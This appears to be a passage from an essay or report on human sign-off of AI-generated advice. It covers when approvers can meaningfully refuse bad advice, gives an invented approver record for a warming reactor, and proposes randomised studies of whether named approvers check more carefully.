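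An approver needs four things to refuse wrong advice more often than right advice: the competence to recognise a fault, enough time to look for one, information from outside the adviser that would look different if the advice were wrong, and the freedom to refuse without being punished. If any of these is missing, the approver will sign both about as readily. The doctors who signed the PxDx refusals had the competence but, according to the former employees, neither the time nor the patient's records. Debby Day had the competence and the records, but she says that taking the time to use them put her job at risk.

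A plant can check whether its approvers are able to catch and refuse bad advice. It can measure how long a proper review takes and confirm that the independent readings are on the screen. To find out whether approvers feel free to refuse, it can look at what happened to those who did. An approver who has never refused anything in a thousand outputs may have an excellent adviser or may have stopped checking, and the plant can find out which by giving the approver wrong advice in a simulator.

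These conditions make a useful review possible but do not ensure that it happens. The lawyer who filed Claude's corrections without reading them seems to have had everything he needed to review them. A plant that can't meet the conditions should stop presenting the signature as a safety check. It could instead rely on a tested gate and name only the owner.

### The approver entry for the warming reactor

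The last blank field in the invented record can now be completed. The people, like the plant, are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approver | **Signer:** Ana Ruiz, shift engineer. Passed the cooling-failure exercise, including two cases of wrong advice, four months ago. **May:** accept, reduce the feed instead, or refuse. The plant does not count refusals against her. **Evidence viewed:** second thermometer, pump current and water temperature, all directly from the control system. **Decision:** closing the feed valve accepted at 02:15, 50 seconds after the proposal. No diagnosis approved, because the adviser withheld it. **If she does not answer:** the proposal goes to the shift manager after one minute and lapses after three. **Owner of the adviser:** Tom Hale, plant manager, who approved its use and answers for its testing, the staffing of the shift and the suspect meter. |

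The entry limits what Ruiz answers for. Her signature covers closing the valve, because she had time to confirm that the vessel was warming and that the procedure allowed her to close it. The record doesn't suggest that she established the cause, which she didn't have time to do. The control system should fill in the times and the readings she opened.

### How to find out whether names improve checking

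Researchers could test whether naming an approver makes people check more carefully by randomly assigning a design office's engineers to three groups. All three would review the same kind of AI drafts, some with planted errors. In the first group, the team would approve each draft without recording a name. In the second, the engineer who reviews the draft would sign it. In the third, the engineer would sign it knowing that a senior colleague will recheck a random sample and discuss the results. The researchers would give every group the same warning about the system's errors, so that the warning could not explain a difference. They would measure how many wrong drafts each group caught, how many correct ones it rejected and how long the reviews took.

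The experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones. If engineers without a named approver catch half of the wrong drafts, each group would need to review about 390 wrong drafts to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement to 60 per cent. The number would be higher if engineers differ greatly in skill. The experiment should also last for months, because people may check carefully when they first sign and less carefully after signing hundreds of drafts.

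In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat have designed a randomised test of a related question: whether telling people beforehand that they will be accountable makes them less likely to follow an algorithm's advice selectively, when it fits their stereotypes.

Researchers could also study California's rule that health insurers must name the professional responsible for a refusal, comparing refusals there before and after the law took effect with those in states without such a rule. Appeals would not be a reliable measure because too few patients make them. Independent doctors would have to judge a random sample of refusals from each state without knowing which ones named the professional responsible.
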